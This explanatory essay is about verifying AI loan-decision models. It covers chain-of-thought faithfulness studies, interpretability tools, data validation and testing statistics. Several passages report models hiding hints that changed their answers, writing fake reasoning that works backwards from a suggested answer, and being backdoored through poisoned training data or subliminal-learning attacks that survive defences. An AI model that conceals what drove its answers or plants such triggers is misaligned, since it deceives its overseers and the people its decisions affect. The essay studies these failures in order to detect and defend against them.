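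Researchers can test faithfulness by planting a hint. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) put 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 models with published weights, first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. When a model switched to the hinted answer, Young checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint.

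The models switched in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no clear link to size. Models acknowledged the hint 79.4% of the time when it came from a supposedly stolen answer key, 53.9% when it came from the professor, and only 35.5% when it was their own supposed earlier answer. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning passages showed signs of the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did, and many chatbots show their users little more than the final answer.

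These percentages depend heavily on how acknowledgement is judged. Young used another language model as the main judge. A second procedure, which combined keyword matching with a panel of three models, put the overall rate at 82.6%. For one model, Qwen3.5-27B, it gave 98.9%, compared with 68.3% from the main judge. The professor's hint ranked second from last under the main judge but first under the second procedure, at 97.3%. By Young's account, an earlier study by Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time, while Young got 74.8% for the same model. Young used more explicit hints and a looser test for acknowledgement, and the model may have changed between the studies. Under both of Young's measures, though, every model sometimes failed to mention a hint that had changed its answer.

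Planted hints are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions. The researchers asked 15 models and one partly trained baseline pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where exactly one answer should be yes. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash usually answered no to both when asked about the Ajay River in India and a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned correctly from the hemispheres for one question, but for the other it wrote that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents.

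Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if the model was much more accurate on one wording than on the other and its errors fitted a general leaning towards yes or no. By this measure, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.49% of 4,834 pairs, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when it reasoned at length, on 0.04%, or two pairs. They acknowledge that a change of wording may instead make a model recall different facts, but they also found traces of the leaning in the models' activations before the reasoning began.

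The rates are much lower than Young's failure rates partly because Young divided only by the cases in which a hint had changed the answer, whereas Arcuschin and colleagues divided by all their question pairs, including the many in which nothing had pushed the model toward either answer. A rate of 0.04% therefore does not mean that a model discloses nearly everything that influences it. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and Arcuschin and colleagues found that newer ones were sometimes less faithful than their predecessors.

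A reader cannot rely on plausibility to spot unfaithful reasoning. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examines models that depart from a source text when their task is to follow it. One Claude model argued in 65.1% of its reasoning passages that the source was misinformation and then departed from it, which would look responsible to anyone who had not seen the original instruction. GPT-4o more often discussed the document's structure in its reasoning without mentioning the departure.

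Correct answers don't show that a model's stated reasoning is faithful, either. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link, across datasets and models, between unfaithful reasoning and wrong answers. Even if the bank's language model predicted defaults well, the bank would not know whether the reasons the model wrote in customers' files were the actual reasons for its predictions.

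### Tracing features inside the model

Another approach is to study the activations directly. Lindsey and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. To get around superposition, they trained a "replacement model" that approximately reproduces the original's activations but builds them from 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. A feature often stands for something a person can name, such as Texas. For a single prompt, they then graphed how the active features influence one another and the output.

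In one test, the researchers gave the model the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph linked Dallas features to Texas features, and linked Texas and "capital" features to the answer, Austin. To check this route in the original model, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features instead. The model then output "Sacramento". This is much better evidence than a plausible story, because the researchers changed a supposed cause and got the effect they had predicted. But the graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so even this simple answer had more than one cause.

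The method can also expose false reasoning. When Lindsey and colleagues gave the model a problem and a suggested answer, it wrote steps that looked like a calculation. Its activations showed that it had instead worked backwards from the suggestion, inventing an intermediate value that would lead to it.

These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The replacement model does not match the original exactly, and the researchers cannot interpret the difference. The method also does not explain how the model selects the earlier words it draws information from. The researchers warn that the method could easily miss a computation that matters for safety, so failing to find one is weak evidence that none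 exists.

In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduces a newer method, the Jacobian lens, for translating activations into words. For each layer, the researchers calculate how a small change in the activations would change the model's final internal state at that point in the text and at later points. They average the results over a thousand prompts to separate what an activation generally leads the model to write from its effect in one context. The model's output step then converts the averaged effect into a ranked list of words.

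When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, for example, the lens picked out "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In another experiment, they asked the model to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then wrote the start of its reply so that it picked the option it had previously rejected. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens, but in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for that option, and its text showed no sign of the conflict.

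Anthropic's summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), begins by comparing the small part of the brain's activity that people can describe with the much larger part they cannot. Most of the model's features likewise lie outside the part that the lens can read. In its basic form, the lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise.

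A striking readout may still be of little use for predicting what a model will do. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested three other tools for reading activations, one of which Karvonen had helped develop. They first collected odd behaviour from ordinary use and edited the prompts to find its causes. For instance, Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the variables "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

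Karvonen and colleagues then gave another AI model the original exchange and a proposed edit, and asked it how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Sometimes they also let it use one of the tools. None of the tools improved its predictions. This held for two target models and for predictors from three companies. The readouts usually included both the thing the edit would change and the behaviour, but hardly ever a statement that one caused the other. For one tool, an explicit causal statement appeared for only 0.6% of the edits that did change the behaviour.

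This negative result is serious but limited. The predictor could read activations but not alter them, so it could not run experiments like swapping Texas for California, and it did not have the Jacobian lens. In earlier studies, the same kinds of tools helped uncover behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model, a task closer to checking whether a model has been compromised. For ordinary behaviour, the bank would learn more by editing an application and running it through the model again.

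### Rudin's case for models that need no explanation

For high-stakes decisions, Rudin recommends building models that people can understand from the start, which she calls inherently interpretable, instead of trying to explain black boxes. What counts as interpretable depends on the field, but for tables of data it usually means a short list of rules or a sum with few terms.

Her evidence includes a simple alternative to COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS produced a model that predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. The two models had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. The CORELS model also leaves less room for data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain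 at least one error.

Although the rules look handmade, CORELS finds them by training. It searches for the list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ sets the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a further rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to earn its place. Searches like this can be very slow in general, though CORELS took less than a minute on the Florida data.

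In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted credit default and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues submitted an interpretable model instead and won a prize. She reports that interpretable models performed as well on the data as black boxes with explanations. This is a competitor's account, but the result fits a wider pattern. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that on tabular data, where each column means something by itself, most methods are about equally accurate and neural networks generally have no advantage.

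Rudin suggests that this pattern arises because, on a limited dataset, many different models may come within a fraction of a percentage point of the lowest error. Statisticians call this group the Rashomon set. If it is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model, though this is not guaranteed for a particular bank's data.

The bank could find out, because loan applications are tabular. Rudin proposes that organisations that introduce black boxes should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, and the bank could write that into its contract. If a short rule list made 510 errors on the 10,000 test applications where the supplier's model made 500, many banks would accept the difference. They would also be safer from crude tampering, since anyone who read the list would notice a rule that approves any amount ending in 13.57. The original test would not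 have caught that rule, so good test results do not make an explanation unnecessary, as a supplier might claim they do.

The case is weaker for images, sound and text, where a single pixel or letter means little by itself. Rudin and colleagues accept that neural networks have the advantage there, and look for interpretable kinds of network. One such network identifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture with stored examples, such as the head of a typical clay-colored sparrow, and adding up the similarities. It is about as accurate as the ordinary networks it was adapted from. But the user learns only which parts look alike, and the layers that compute the similarity remain hard to interpret. The networks that Rudin and colleagues cite as matching the accuracy of black boxes are for image recognition, so it remains unclear whether anything similar could replace a large language model.

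### Interpretable models that stay secret

A simple model can also be a black box to everyone outside the company that owns it. According to Rudin, experts designed COMPAS by hand, and its documentation indicates that people could interpret it if its owner published the formula. The owner has little reason to publish it, because few customers would pay for three rules they could copy onto a card.

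Zhong and colleagues designed a method that gives true explanations while revealing as little as possible, because they worry that lenders will avoid interpretable models if every honest explanation helps a competitor copy them. Suppose a lender's secret rule is to refuse everyone with an income below $5,000. The lender may tell a 20-year-old applicant that it refused her because her income is below $5,000 and she is 20 or younger. Zhong and colleagues count this explanation as faithful because it includes the whole real rule and the model does refuse everyone who fits the description.

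By that definition they are right, but the applicant could easily conclude that her age had counted against her and that she should apply again at 21. The explanation correctly describes whom the model refuses but is misleading about why. The bank also has to rely on the supplier's honesty. It could submit more applications that fit the description and check that the model refuses them, but it could not try them all.

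## Why data are easier to validate than the model trained on them

A bank cannot test a model on every possible loan application, but it may be able to check every record the supplier used to train it. Suppose the supplier hands over a file of 100,000 past loans, each labeled to show whether the customer repaid. Nobody can list all the inputs the model will receive, but the training file is finite, and many errors in a record are visible in the record itself.

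Clean data do not guarantee a good model, though, and some harmful data can pass every check.

### Checking a loan dataset

The bank would probably start with a schema, a description of what each column may contain. Age might have to be a whole number between 18 and 110, the loan amount positive, and the label either "repaid" or "defaulted". A program compares each record with the schema and lists the violations. *Data Collection and Quality Challenges in Deep Learning* (2021) describes a tool for data that keep arriving, Google's TensorFlow Data Validation, which generates a schema from earlier datasets and, once a user has approved the schema, checks new datasets against it. When new data break a rule, the user decides whether to fix the data or update the schema. For instance, if the bank raises its maximum loan from $50,000 to $60,000, a correct record of a $55,000 loan will set off an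 alert.

Checks of this kind are practical even on a huge scale. Google validates petabytes of production data every day, according to Colyer in *Putting Machine Learning into Production Systems*. The checks are worthwhile because errors in the input data can cancel out any gains in speed and accuracy from better algorithms, as Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019) explain in *Data Validation for Machine Learning*.

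A record can satisfy the schema and still be wrong. If one branch enters monthly income in a column meant for annual income, a figure of 4,000 may still fall within the permitted range. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (2023), which describes a validation system at Meta, notes that most machine learning pipelines have some schema validation but still suffer many data corruptions. Meta's engineers therefore summarise each new batch of data and compare the summary with those of earlier batches. In the bank's file, this comparison would show the average income at that branch falling to about a twelfth of its previous level. Most validation methods also raise false alarms about expected changes, such as a rush of applications before Christmas.

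A computer can find duplicates among 100,000 records without comparing all of the roughly 5 billion pairs. It sorts the file so that identical records sit next to each other, then reads through it once. Duplicates matter because a record that appears fifty times counts fifty times in the loss, and one that appears in both the training and the test data makes the test too easy. *Data Quality Awareness* (2024) also describes outlier detectors, which flag records that differ sharply from the rest. A person still has to decide whether an outlier is a typing error, an attack or a correct record of an unusually rich customer.

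To check the labels, the bank needs evidence from outside the file. It could draw 500 records at random and compare each label with the payment ledger. If 10 are wrong, the error rate in the whole file is probably near 2%. No ledger can show whether the applicants the bank refused would have repaid, because the bank never lent to them. Better labels can improve a model. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), which studies models that predict reoffending, reports that a much larger set of automatically labelled outcomes improved predictions and reduced disparities in error rates.

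The bank should also count how many records it has for each kind of applicant. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, left groups with fewer than 100 test records out of their fairness statistics. Coverage gets harder to check when the bank considers combinations of characteristics. Five age bands, two sexes, ten regions and four kinds of employment make 400 combinations, with an average of 250 records each. Adding three questions with four possible answers each raises the total to 25,600 combinations and lowers the average to about four records. Many combinations would have none, so a dataset can cover each group separately and still have too few records to show much about many kinds of applicant.

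Origin records describe where the data came from. According to Shen and colleagues, they can include licences, the vendors that collected or labelled the data, and the contracts between data providers and the developer. These records go well beyond the summaries that transparency laws require. A bank with such records could ask a vendor to confirm a sale, or compare a sample of applications with the original forms, though forged records might pass both checks.

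Finally, the bank can check that nobody has changed the file since the inspection. A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 computes a short value, called a hash, from a file of any length. Changing one digit of one applicant's income produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. Zhang and Chu checked the SHA-256 hash of every array of weights and inputs before each run of their experiments. A matching hash shows that the bank has the file it inspected, but it doesn't show that the contents are correct, because a supplier can compute the hash of a poisoned file just as easily.

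### Two million checks and a billion forms

If the bank runs 20 checks on each record, it has to make

100,000 × 20 = 2,000,000 checks

which a laptop can finish quickly if the checks are as simple as comparing an age with a range. Each check has a definite answer, and a failure points to a particular record. The supplier can correct or delete that record, although it then has to train the model again, because deleting a record does nothing to a model that has already learned from it.

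Now suppose that the application form consists of 30 yes/no questions. The number of ways to fill it in is

2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824

or about 1.07 billion. Even if all 100,000 training records were different, they would cover fewer than one in 10,000 of the possible forms.

Validating data has less of an advantage when the form is short, because a small model can be tested on every possible set of answers. Thirty yes-or-no questions can be answered in 1.07 billion ways. A fast computer that ran the model on a million forms a second would test them all in about 18 minutes. But every extra question doubles the number, and at 60 questions the same computer would need about 36,500 years. Real forms also ask for amounts. With 80 possible ages, incomes in whole dollars up to $200,000 and loan amounts in cents up to $100,000, there are about 160 trillion combinations, even without names or addresses.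 A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments has 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts that are just 20 fragments long.

Most of these inputs will never occur, and the bank only needs the model to behave well on those that do. But nobody can know in advance which inputs will occur, and a customer who knows about a backdoor can fill in the form to trigger it.

Even with a complete list of the model's outputs, the bank would not know which ones were wrong. The bank can check data by comparing each record with a written rule, but if it had a rule that gave the right decision for every possible application, it would not need the model. It can write down some requirements, such as a maximum error rate and compliance with discrimination law, but it will leave out others that seem too obvious to mention. For example, few banks would think to specify that the last digits of the loan amount must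 not affect the decision. Once someone does, the bank can easily find the crude backdoor from earlier by taking a single application that the model refuses and trying all 10,000 endings from 00.00 to 99.99.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) notes that developers test models on specific cases, which is of limited use for judging how completely a model covers its task. It adds that machine learning models lack the modular structure of ordinary software, so the cause of an error is hard to locate and a short patch will not remove all the model's errors.

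Correcting one error in a model can introduce others. Suppose the four-number loan score from the beginning wrongly refuses some 70-year-old applicants. Raising the age weight by 0.1 adds 7 points to their scores, but it also adds 3 points to the score of every 30-year-old, and the bank may now approve some whom it was right to refuse. A developer would normally fix such an error in a neural network by training it further on corrected examples. This can change many weights at once and may introduce new mistakes, so the bank would have to repeat its tests.

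### Different models from the same valid data

Suppose every record in the training file is correct, but every applicant without a credit history is under 21. One model might learn to penalise youth and another to penalise a missing credit history. Both fit the data and get the same score on held-out records from the same source. When a 45-year-old who has just moved to the country applies, the first model approves the loan and the second refuses it. Checking individual records would not reveal this difference, because every record is correct.

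D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. They trained 50 image-recognition models that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. The models averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a spread of only about a tenth of a percentage point, but their results varied much more on altered images. They found similar problems in medical and language models, and identify underspecification as a key reason models do unexpectedly badly in real use.

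The models can also disagree about ordinary test cases. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,000 models on five kinds of medical image, in 20 groups of 50. Within a group, the models differed only in the random starting weights of their last layer. All but two of the 1,000 were statistically indistinguishable from the best model in their group. Yet one group of blood-cell models gave conflicting diagnoses for 1.2% of the images, and one group of breast-ultrasound models did so for 50%.

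The 50% figure includes every image on which even one of the 50 models disagreed with the others, so two models picked at random would disagree much less often. Models can also be "statistically indistinguishable" despite large differences in accuracy when the test set is small. In another group of ultrasound models, accuracy varied by as much as 16%, and the test still could not tell them apart. More generally, according to the 2026 work on reoffending, the number of equally good models matters less than how far their predictions overlap, and disagreement may be much milder than a worst-case analysis suggests.

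Better models tend to disagree less with each other. When Lockfisch and colleagues used a larger network for the ultrasounds, average accuracy rose from 84.7% to 89.1%, and the share of images on which all 50 models agreed rose by 12.8 percentage points. For X-rays, accuracy hardly changed, but the level of agreement changed for 13.4% of the images. Replacing a model can therefore affect many individual patients even when average accuracy hardly changes.

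Lockfisch and colleagues recommend training several models and sending the cases on which they disagree to a human expert. The bank could ask its supplier for five versions trained with different random seeds and have a loan officer decide the applications on which they disagree. This would help with errors that arise by chance in training, but not with a mistake that all five models share or a backdoor that the supplier planted in every version.

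### What changes after the data checks

The developer's choices also shape the model. Two suppliers with identical files may choose different network sizes or stop training at different times. Either could also fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on a smaller dataset, or edit the weights directly. The bank's approval of the original file does not cover these steps, and without some proof that training was done as claimed, the bank cannot be sure that the supplier used the file.

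Even a finished model can make different decisions depending on how a computer runs it. Computers round numbers when they multiply and add, and companies often use coarser rounding to save time and memory. Zhang and Chu tested this with a language model of 4 billion weights that classified mortgage applications and other records. With precise 32-bit arithmetic, it made the same 204,204 decisions as the reference version on three processors. In a common 8-bit format, which rounds the weights as well as the calculations, 1,789 of its 69,370 mortgage decisions changed, or about 2.6%.

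For a larger model, the 8-bit format changed the result of a fairness audit. The model classified 54% of people as employed, compared with 45% under precise arithmetic. It then passed a test for differences between men and women that the precise version had failed. Zhang and Chu stress that this does not show the 8-bit version is fairer. When they made both versions classify the same number of people as employed, the 8-bit version failed one of the two measures it had passed.

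These results matter less for a conventional loan classifier. Changes that affected only how the processor multiplied and added numbers altered at most 23 of the language model's mortgage decisions, and none of the decisions of the simpler models based on weighted sums or decision trees. The 4-billion-weight model was also rather poor at the mortgage task to begin with. Still, a bank that uses a language model should test it with the software, hardware and number format it will use for real customers, because a matching hash on the weights does not guarantee the same decisions.

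### Harmful data that pass the checks

So far the data checks have worked, and the problems have come from what they don't cover. The checks can also miss the harmful records they are meant to find, especially in the enormous datasets used to train language models.

Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that planting a backdoor in a language model depended on the number of poisoned documents in its training data, and hardly at all on their percentage. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to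 make models of every size produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, but 100 were not. The models wrote normally when the trigger was absent.

For the largest model, the 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If the average document were about 750 words long, the full dataset would contain roughly 260 million documents. A reviewer who read 10,000 of them at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing at least one poisoned document. Software can scan the whole dataset because it is finite, but someone has to specify what to search for.

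Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, so the result may not extend to more complicated ones, which may need more poisoned documents. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot. They also point out that defenders have an advantage, because they can inspect the data and the model after the attacker has chosen the poisoned documents.

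That advantage is smaller if the harmful records look harmless to a reader. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and re-examines it. In a typical experiment, researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, ask it to continue lists of random numbers, and keep only the answers that consist entirely of correctly formatted numbers. They then train a "student" model on these lists, which never mention cats, and it sometimes starts to name cats as its favourite animal.

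Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile in the models they could study in detail. It depended on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves computing resources by training a small addition to the original weights and leaving those weights unchanged. The effect was weak or absent if the addition was too small or too large, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the context. In one experiment, a student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 50.4% of answers when the test began with the same standard instruction as the training examples, and in 12.9% when the researchers left that instruction out.

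This makes accidental transmission look less worrying, at least for the models they tested. But Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in OpenAI's commercial GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. Nief and colleagues could not check whether the same explanation applies to those models, because OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning method.

An attacker may also be able to make subliminal learning more robust. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) turned it into an attack and report that it worked regardless of which model produced the data and which model learned from them. The attack survived all 11 defences they tried on the data, including having another model paraphrase every example. They also used it to plant behaviour that a password triggers. The failed defences show that a defender can know about the attack and still have no working filter, but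 they don't prove the paper's stronger claim that nobody could filter out the poison, even knowing exactly how the attacker had added it.

Checking records one at a time is a poor way to find this kind of problem. According to Nief and colleagues, the student seems to acquire the preference while learning to match the teacher's slight tendencies in choosing digits. Such a tendency is a pattern across thousands of lists, and each list can be acceptable by itself. Testing every subset of the lists for its effect on a model is also impossible, because 10,000 lists have 2 to the power of 10,000 subsets, far more than the number of possible loan forms.

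Nief and colleagues report that Schrodi and other researchers eliminated the original effect by ignoring, during training, the digits on which the teacher and the student would have made different predictions. This method is applied to the data, but finding those digits requires both models. The bank can rely only on the supplier's statement about which models, if any, were used to produce its training file.

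Draganov and colleagues recommend supplementing data checks with audits of the trained model and methods that examine its weights. The bank has already run its first such audit, in which the model made 500 errors on 10,000 held-out applications.

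## What a held-out test establishes

Some people think that a good enough test makes explanation unnecessary, and that if the model made only 500 errors on 10,000 applications, the bank doesn't need to know how it works. There is a precedent in medicine, where doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism. It is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Persuasive explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that they were wrong.

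Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) make a similar case for AI in *Beyond Explainability*. They want regulators to rely more on model validation because explanations can be expensive or misleading. They would accept an opaque system in finance or medicine if independent bodies had validated it before and after its release, but they still want developers to provide explanations where the cost is reasonable. They leave open how far anyone can assess validity. The bank can answer much of that question with the statistics of sampling.

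### How precisely the bank knows the error rate

Suppose the model errs on a fraction θ of the applications the bank will receive. If the bank tests it on m applications drawn at random from the same population, each one is like the toss of a biased coin that lands on "error" with probability θ. The number of errors then follows the binomial distribution:

P(k errors) = C(m, k) × θᵏ × (1 − θ)ᵐ⁻ᵏ

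Here C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the m applications the model gets wrong. *Some uses of the binomial distribution* (Hsu, 2023) gives the expected number of errors as mθ and the variance as mθ(1 − θ). If the true error rate is 5%, the bank should expect 500 errors in 10,000 applications, with a standard deviation of √475, or about 22.

The bank has to reason in the opposite direction, from the 500 errors to the unknown θ. For each possible value of θ, it can calculate the probability of 500 or more errors and the probability of 500 or fewer. It then discards every value for which either probability is below 2.5%. The remaining values, from 4.58% to 5.45%, form the exact 95% confidence interval. The 95% describes the method. If many banks ran such tests, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

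There is also a formula that needs only a pocket calculator. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, derives it by bounding the probability that the observed error rate lands far from θ. The proof applies Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can greatly exceed its average, to an exponential of the error count. Because the cases are independent, the average of that exponential is a product of m identical factors. Choosing the exponent that gives the tightest bound, and then simplifying, shows that the observed rate misses θ by more than t with probability at most 2e^(−2mt²). Setting this equal to δ, the risk of error the bank will accept, and solving for t gives the margin:

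t = √(ln(2/δ) / 2m)

For δ = 0.05 and m = 10,000, the margin is 1.36 percentage points, so the interval runs from 3.64% to 6.36%. This is about three times as wide as the exact interval because the formula must hold for every possible error rate, including rates near 50%, where results vary most. The difference is smaller when errors are common. In Langford's example, a weather classifier makes 38 errors in 100 predictions. With δ = 0.1, the formula gives an interval from 26% to 50%, and the exact method gives 30% to 47%.

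Neither method depends on how the model works. The interval would be the same for a four-number score and a network with billions of weights, as long as both made 500 errors. This is the best argument for testing models instead of explaining them, and it is correct about average error. Langford notes that the guarantee holds only for a model the developer committed to before seeing the test cases. The bank would therefore need a new file to test a corrected version.

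### The chance of meeting a rare fault

An average can hide a fault that affects very few applications. Suppose a fault affects a fraction p of them. A randomly chosen test case avoids it with probability 1 − p, and n independent cases all avoid it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one test case meets the fault is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table applies this formula to the bank's test. The last column gives the number of cases the bank would need for a 95% chance of encountering the fault at least once.

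| Applications affected | Expected in a million | Chance of appearing in 10,000 cases | Cases needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 99.995% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 63% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 9.5% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 1% | 3 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 0.1% | 30 million |

If the last four digits of loan amounts were random, one application in 10,000 would end in 13.57, and the bank's test would have a 63% chance of including one. But most people ask for round amounts, so the real chance is probably much lower. A supplier could also choose a trigger that occurs once in 10 million applications. A bank that received a million applications a year would need 30 years to have a 95% chance of receiving one with the trigger.

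The same formula gives an upper limit for a kind of failure that the bank looked for and did not find. To get 95% confidence, set the probability of seeing no failures to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when some were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. After 100 operations without a particular complication, a surgeon can be 95% confident only that its rate is no higher than about 3%.

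For the bank, n is 10,000 and the limit is 0.03%. If the bank saw no failures of a given kind in its test, such failures could still affect up to 300 in every million applications.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper limits like this one can mislead when people use them in further calculations. For example, if the bank looked for 100 kinds of failure, found none and added up the limits, it would plan for failures in 3% of applications, even though the 100 rates are very unlikely to all be at their limits. The paper recommends starting from what is already known about the likely rate, then using the full range of uncertainty in later calculations.

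That advice is useful for thinking about sabotage. Suppose the bank initially sees a 1% chance that the supplier planted a backdoor whose trigger occurs in one application in 10 million. Even if the bank would recognise the backdoor on sight, a model that has one would pass the test 99.9% of the time. After a pass, the probability of a backdoor is

(0.01 × 0.999) / (0.01 × 0.999 + 0.99) ≈ 0.00999

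or 0.999%, so the test has given the bank almost no reason to trust the supplier more.

### Faults that appear without being noticed

The table shows when a fault is likely to appear, but the bank also has to recognise it. If a compromise adds 10 errors to the expected 500, the total is less than half a standard deviation above average. An uncompromised model with a 5% error rate would make at least 510 errors in about a third of such tests. The bank would need about 190,000 test cases for an increase of 0.1 percentage points to put the total two standard deviations above the expected number, and would also have to know the uncompromised model's error rate precisely.

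The backdoor might add fewer than 10 errors. It approves everyone who uses the trigger, but an approval is wrong only if the applicant would not have repaid. If a tenth of applicants default, 100 applications with the trigger would produce about 10 bad approvals, and the other 90 would count as correct.

Bank staff could read through the wrong decisions. If they sorted these decisions by loan amount and found 10 approvals for amounts ending in 13.57, they would probably investigate. A trigger that combined several ordinary details would be harder to spot, because the staff don't know why the model made its other 500 mistakes either. An explanation of each error would help them separate the suspicious cases from the rest, so testing is not a good substitute for explanation here.

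### Butler and Finelli on ultra-high reliability

Engineers faced a similar problem with the software that controls aircraft and nuclear reactors. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers systems that must have a failure probability of no more than about one in 10 million to one in a billion on a mission lasting 1 to 10 hours. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing in 10 hours would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. If testers ran 10,000 copies at once, they would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

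Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also considered two ways to avoid so much testing. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate from how quickly the failure rate falls. In one program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% after six fixes. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

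The other approach is to run several versions of a program and let them vote. Suppose three loan models each err on one application in 1,000. If their errors are independent, at least two of them will be wrong on the same application only about three times in a million. But if the same applications are hard for all three, they could be wrong together as often as once in 1,000. Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. The bank couldn't assume independence for models trained on the same data, and testing for shared failures at such low rates would again require millions of cases.

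Testing takes less time when a system receives few inputs in use and engineers can supply them much faster, but someone still has to determine whether each answer is correct. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a month, tested at a tenth of a second per input, would need only 16 days of testing. The bank could also test its loan model far faster than customers send in applications. It could run 30 million made-up applications overnight, but it would have no repayment records to compare the results with.

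Other specialists are also cautious about such claims. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level, while recognising that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

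When errors are accidental, a bank does not need the reliability of an aircraft, because one wrong decision in 10 million loans would cost it very little. A deliberate fault is different because someone who knows about it can trigger it as often as they like.

### When future applications differ from the test

All these calculations assume that the test cases and the future cases are independent draws from the same population. Langford calls independence the only assumption in his framework that nobody can verify. It would fail, for example, if the bank's 10,000 applications came from 2,000 households that each sent five nearly identical forms. The file would then contain only about 2,000 separate pieces of evidence, and the rule of three would give a limit of 0.15%, five times as high as before.

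The population can change as well, which researchers call distribution shift. Suppose 9,000 of the test applicants have a credit history and 1,000 do not, and the model makes 360 errors in the first group and 140 in the second. The error rates are 4% and 14%, and the overall rate is 5%. If the bank then opens branches near universities and applicants without a credit history come to make up 40% of the total, the overall rate becomes

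0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 14% = 8%

even though the model has not changed. Error rates within a group can shift too, for instance in a recession, and models with equal scores on the original data may respond differently to the new conditions, as the work on underspecification found.

The bank's test file probably has this problem from the start, because it contains no outcomes for applicants whom staff refused, yet the model will have to assess similar people.

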